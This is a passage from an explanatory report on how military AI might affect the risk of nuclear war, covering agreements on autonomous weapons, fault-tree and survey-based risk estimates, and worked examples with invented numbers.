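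Under the new agreement, states would share information about autonomous systems they have deployed, and tell each other when one has an accident. This is a confidence-building measure, a step that makes accidental war less likely without limiting how many weapons a state can own. It would build on a political declaration on military AI that sixty countries have endorsed.

The main difficulty is that nobody can see how autonomous a weapon is. A drone under human control can look exactly like one that chooses its own targets, and a software update can turn one into the other. States may also refuse to share information that reveals their weapons' abilities or helps a rival improve its own. Horowitz expects American governments to be particularly cautious about sharing such information with China.

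Rules about behaviour could avoid part of the problem. In the earlier example of a patrol drone and a warship, the exchange began when the drone switched on its targeting radar. Two navies could agree to keep these radars off on their uncrewed craft within a certain distance of each other's ships. A ship's crew can detect a radar without knowing anything about the drone's software, so either side could tell when the other broke the rule.

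Horowitz thinks such an agreement would work best in peacetime. Once a war begins, neither side is likely to announce where its drones are. The agreement could still help, since its purpose is to stop an accident from starting the war. But governments that expect fewer accidents might send their drones closer to each other, which would offset some of the benefit.

Perry World House argues that an agreement on AI could stay relevant for years because armed forces are slow to absorb the technology. It considers this more important than how quickly the technology itself changes, a common objection to any such agreement. It adds that companies have already published some of their testing practices, which negotiators could refer to without exposing secret programmes.

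States might also share technology that makes weapons safer without making them more effective. Horowitz's example is the electronic lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear warhead, which protects everyone and gives its owner no advantage in a war. He admits that the AI equivalent is unclear, because a method that makes software more reliable usually also makes it a better weapon.

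## What the estimates of nuclear risk say, and what AI could change in them

Governments set up hotlines and promise human control of nuclear weapons to lower the chance of nuclear war, but nobody knows how high that chance is. Researchers have estimated it from the historical record, a model of how warning systems fail, and expert forecasts. They rarely asked about AI, so estimating its effect means working out which parts of each estimate it could change.

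### The record since 1945

Nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states became possible in 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon, and none has happened in the 77 years since. If the yearly risk had been constant, the chance of 77 years without such a war would be (1 − risk)⁷⁷.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without a nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
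| 4% | 4% |

A yearly risk of 4 per cent is hard to reconcile with the record. But the record is only twice as likely with a risk of 0.1 per cent as with a risk of 1 per cent, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. The risk also can't have been constant, since it was surely higher during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 than in most other years.

World War II, the only war in which a country has used nuclear weapons, is little help in estimating the risk of nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that Japan did not know the weapons existed, so the United States could not have forced it to surrender by threatening to use them.

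Actual fighting provides even less evidence. None of Clary's three conflicts between nuclear-armed states went nuclear, but there would have been a 5 per cent chance of that outcome even if each conflict had had a 63 per cent chance of going nuclear.

### A model of launches on false alarms

With so few wars to count, one alternative is to count the smaller failures that could lead to one. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch because it mistook a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a method that engineers apply to nuclear power plants. It works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In simplified form, each kind of false alarm adds

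alarms per year × chance that the alarm reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

The alarm data are American and cover 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 alarms a year were serious enough for officers to confer about them. Each year, either none or two of these led to a threat-assessment conference. Barrett and his co-authors knew of only one false alarm, in any year, that made a leader consider launching. It happened in 1995, when Russia's warning system mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile.

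No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the model has no launches from which to estimate the last probability in the chain. It starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the known cases. After *n* cases without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). With only the 1995 case, that is 1 in 3, which depends far more on the starting assumption than on evidence.

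The model's average estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch is 2 per cent a year. The median is 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the estimates fall between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average drops to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues checked the result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, but so short a record is evidence only against a risk above about 8 per cent a year. They also compared it with Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1 per cent a year for nuclear war between the two countries from all causes. Their average for this single cause is twice as high, so at least one of the two estimates is substantially wrong.

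They admit that the model probably overstates the chance of a crisis, because it relies mostly on Cold War history. The model also assumes that Russia's warning system behaves like America's and leaves out many ways things could go wrong. They advise readers to rely more on the ranges than on any single figure.

The fault tree has no branch for AI, but it does have places where AI would enter. One is the time needed to expose a false alarm. In the model, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is

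e^(−*w*/*y*)

where *w* is the time available and *y* the average time needed to resolve an alarm. Suppose officers have 7 minutes and need 5 on average. About 25 per cent of alarms would still be open at the deadline. If AI gave them 3 more minutes, the figure would fall to 14 per cent, and if it instead halved the time they needed, to 6 per cent. But the benefit of the 3 extra minutes would disappear if automation bias made leaders twice as likely to launch on the remaining alarms.

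In the model, the risk seems to depend heavily on how much time leaders have. The median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed the other was doing so. Keeping the submarines that far away would give leaders much more additional time than AI is likely to.

### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

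In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of nuclear experts on this question. They asked how likely it was that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median answer was 5 per cent among 110 experts, 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters (people whose past forecasts of world events had been unusually accurate) and 10 per cent in a separate sample of 401 members of the public.

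Estimates varied widely around the medians, with the middle half of the experts ranging from 1 to 18.5 per cent. The superforecasters' record is a reason to give their estimates more weight, but most of the evidence for such skill comes from questions that resolved within six months.

Earlier surveys asked about different events, which makes them hard to compare even after converting them to yearly rates:

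| Who and when | Event | Yearly equivalent of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.06% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 0.05% |

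The 2005 figure is high partly because 79 per cent of those experts expected terrorists to carry out the attack. The estimates from the two groups of superforecasters are also hard to reconcile. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so killing that many should be much less likely than killing 10 million, yet the 2022 group gave it a slightly higher yearly chance than the other group gave to killing 10 million. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which may explain some of the difference. Another forecasting project that year, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, with an accident or false alarm as the most likely cause.

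The 2024 survey came closest to measuring the effect of AI with a question about policy. Experts and superforecasters estimated how the risk of catastrophe would change if the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain agreed on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and on a moratorium on high-risk AI in those systems. The median expert thought this would cut the risk by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. Nobody thought it would raise the risk.

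These answers don't isolate AI's effect. The policy doesn't cover AI in conventional war, and it would still allow low-risk AI that might make nuclear war less likely. Some of the benefit could also come from five rivals working together. Experts do seem to see high-risk AI in nuclear command as a danger worth removing, though not as the main source of nuclear risk.

AI might make retaliation uncertain by making submarines easier to track. Williams and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, better tracking had made American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines much less reliable for retaliation. The median forecast didn't change, which is surprising given how much of the debate about AI concerns submarines. Some participants may have expected land-based missiles to keep deterrence intact.

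### How far experts disagree about escalation

The Carnegie Endowment study looked at what happens once a crisis has begun. In 2024 it brought together 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters for three workshops on imaginary crises in 2029, involving the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants then estimated the chance of escalation from each of these steps to the next:

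1. 100 more people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary uses one against an American state.

The estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. In one Chinese scenario, one participant's numbers implied about a 1 in 11 chance of reaching the last step, while another's implied about 1 in a billion trillion. The study acknowledges that differences between extremely small numbers probably mean little. But smaller disagreements about each step also grow quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance gets 1 in 100,000 overall, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets 1 in 10 billion.

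Expertise didn't explain the differences, since nuclear specialists were no more or less worried than the other participants. The study counted any nuclear explosion outside a state's own territory as use, including a test over the open sea, so its estimates aren't directly comparable with the forecasts of 10 million deaths.

None of the five steps concerned AI. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), a project by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, did cover AI, but it asked professional forecasters how likely confidence-building measures were to succeed. At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, participants sorted the uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight groups. They saw less risk in weapons research and possibly extreme risk in advice to decision-makers. Their ranking is useful but can't replace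 a forecast, and none of the forecasts above isolates AI's effect on the chance of nuclear war.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Without such a forecast, the best we can do is work out what someone would have to believe for AI to raise or lower the total. Suppose there are 0.2 conflicts a year between nuclear-armed states, or one every five years. Each has a 1 per cent chance of going nuclear, and the risk outside conflict is 0.05 per cent a year. The total is

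0.2 × 1% + 0.05% = 0.25% a year

If AI doubled the number of conflicts but halved the risk outside conflicts by making peacetime warning more reliable, the total risk would rise to 0.4 × 1% + 0.025%, or about 0.43 per cent. To bring it back to 0.25 per cent, AI would also have to cut the chance that each conflict goes nuclear from 1 per cent to about 0.56 per cent, a reduction of 44 per cent.

The answer flips if conflicts are less dangerous to begin with. In this table, AI again doubles the conflicts and halves the outside risk, and only the chance per conflict varies:

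| Chance that a conflict goes nuclear | Yearly risk before AI | Yearly risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.052% | 0.029% |
| 0.1% | 0.070% | 0.065% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 2.05% | 4.03% |

The break-even point is a chance of 1 in 800. Above that, the extra conflicts do more harm than the better warning does good.

The result can also reverse if the risk outside conflicts is higher. In the fault-tree model, false alarms in calm periods contribute about 1 per cent a year, or half of the average risk. If we use that figure instead of 0.05 per cent and return the chance per conflict to 1 per cent, AI would lower the total from 1.2 to 0.9 per cent. But if leaders would never believe an alarm in peacetime, there would be almost no risk outside conflicts for AI to reduce.

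Doubling the number of conflicts would be a large effect, and the evidence that AI makes conflicts more common is mixed. If AI raised the number by only 10 per cent in the original example, the total would fall slightly, to 0.245 per cent. An increase of 12.5 per cent would exactly cancel the benefit of halving the outside risk.

### The least certain number

The number of conflicts is the easiest of the three to estimate. Clary's three cases in 77 years come to about 0.04 a year, and a looser definition that includes smaller clashes could give 0.2 or more. The range is wide mostly because it depends on what we count as a conflict.

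The outside risk is harder to estimate, because governments keep recent false-alarm data secret and nobody knows how a leader would react to a convincing alarm. But false alarms happen often enough that a government could count its own.

The chance that a conflict goes nuclear is probably the least known. The survey by Williams and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much people disagree about it. Participants said how much their forecast would rise if fighting between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people in a year. The median expert would multiply it by 3.1 and the median superforecaster by 2.8. Applying these multipliers to the median forecasts, 5 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters, implies that such a conflict would add roughly 11 and 2 percentage points respectively.

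Those figures reflect more than the danger of the fighting, because forecasters would also infer from a war that relations were worse than they had thought. The multipliers vary by conflict. For fighting between India and Pakistan, the median expert would multiply the forecast by only 1.4 and the median superforecaster wouldn't change it.

The fault-tree model implies something much worse, that roughly one severe crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch. In the model, the average chance of a severe crisis is about 2.7 per cent a year, and mistaken launches during crises add about 1 per cent a year. One in three seems too high, but the model's central estimate counts only one such crisis, the one over Cuba, and a single crisis without a mistaken launch can't refute it.

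When an estimate is this uncertain, the high values have the most effect on the average. Suppose we think the chance per conflict is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent. The average is 0.505 per cent, well above the break-even point of 1 in 800 (0.125 per cent). AI would then raise the expected risk from about 0.15 to 0.23 per cent a year, even though there is a 50 per cent chance that it lowers the risk.

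### Why the numbers change together

The example so far changes each number separately, but a war also makes false alarms more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues assume that the rule requiring two kinds of sensor holds only in calm periods, and that one kind can be enough in a crisis. They cite Blair's account that NORAD gave intelligence about the enemy's intentions as much weight as satellites or radar, and that any two of the three could justify high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis, the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence.

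According to Blair, NORAD treated an unexplained sensor failure in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, because it worried that saboteurs might have caused it. Such failures would be common in a war that damages radars and satellites.

This is why crises account for half the risk in the model while taking up very little time. With a 2.7 per cent chance of a crisis each year, lasting about three weeks, the two countries would average 14 hours of crisis a year. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary hour. A technology that adds a few weeks of fighting could undo years of improvement in peacetime warning.

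Better warning would help during wars too, so AI could also lower the chance that each conflict goes nuclear. Suppose false alarms make up a quarter of the 1 per cent chance in the worked example, and AI halves that part. The chance per conflict falls to 0.875 per cent, and the total with twice as many conflicts is about 0.38 per cent instead of 0.43. For the same halving to bring the total back to 0.25 per cent, false alarms would have to make up nearly 90 per cent of the chance per conflict.

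The line between peace and conflict isn't clear either. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment workshops thought that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance it would do so before 100 people had died. The risk from false alarms could therefore rise sharply in a crisis that never becomes a war.

A single use of AI can affect several numbers at once. Rendall and colleagues warn that an enemy could compromise a government's systems in a cyberattack without the government knowing. The government might then enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided, and find during the fighting that its warning network had failed.

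Fear of nuclear war, however, makes leaders more cautious about conflict. The Carnegie Endowment study cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022, American intelligence agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that President Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Former Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said that fear of nuclear use was partly why the United States hesitated to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons. He said that even a rise in the risk "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious.

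Leaders could react to AI in the same way. Suppose AI doubles the chance that a conflict goes nuclear, from 1 to 2 per cent, and the outside risk stays at 0.05 per cent a year. If fear of escalation cuts the number of conflicts from 0.2 to 0.08 a year, the total annual risk falls from 0.25 to 0.21 per cent. If the number falls only to 0.15, the total rises to 0.35 per cent. If leaders don't notice the added danger and the number stays at 0.2, the total rises to 0.45 per cent.
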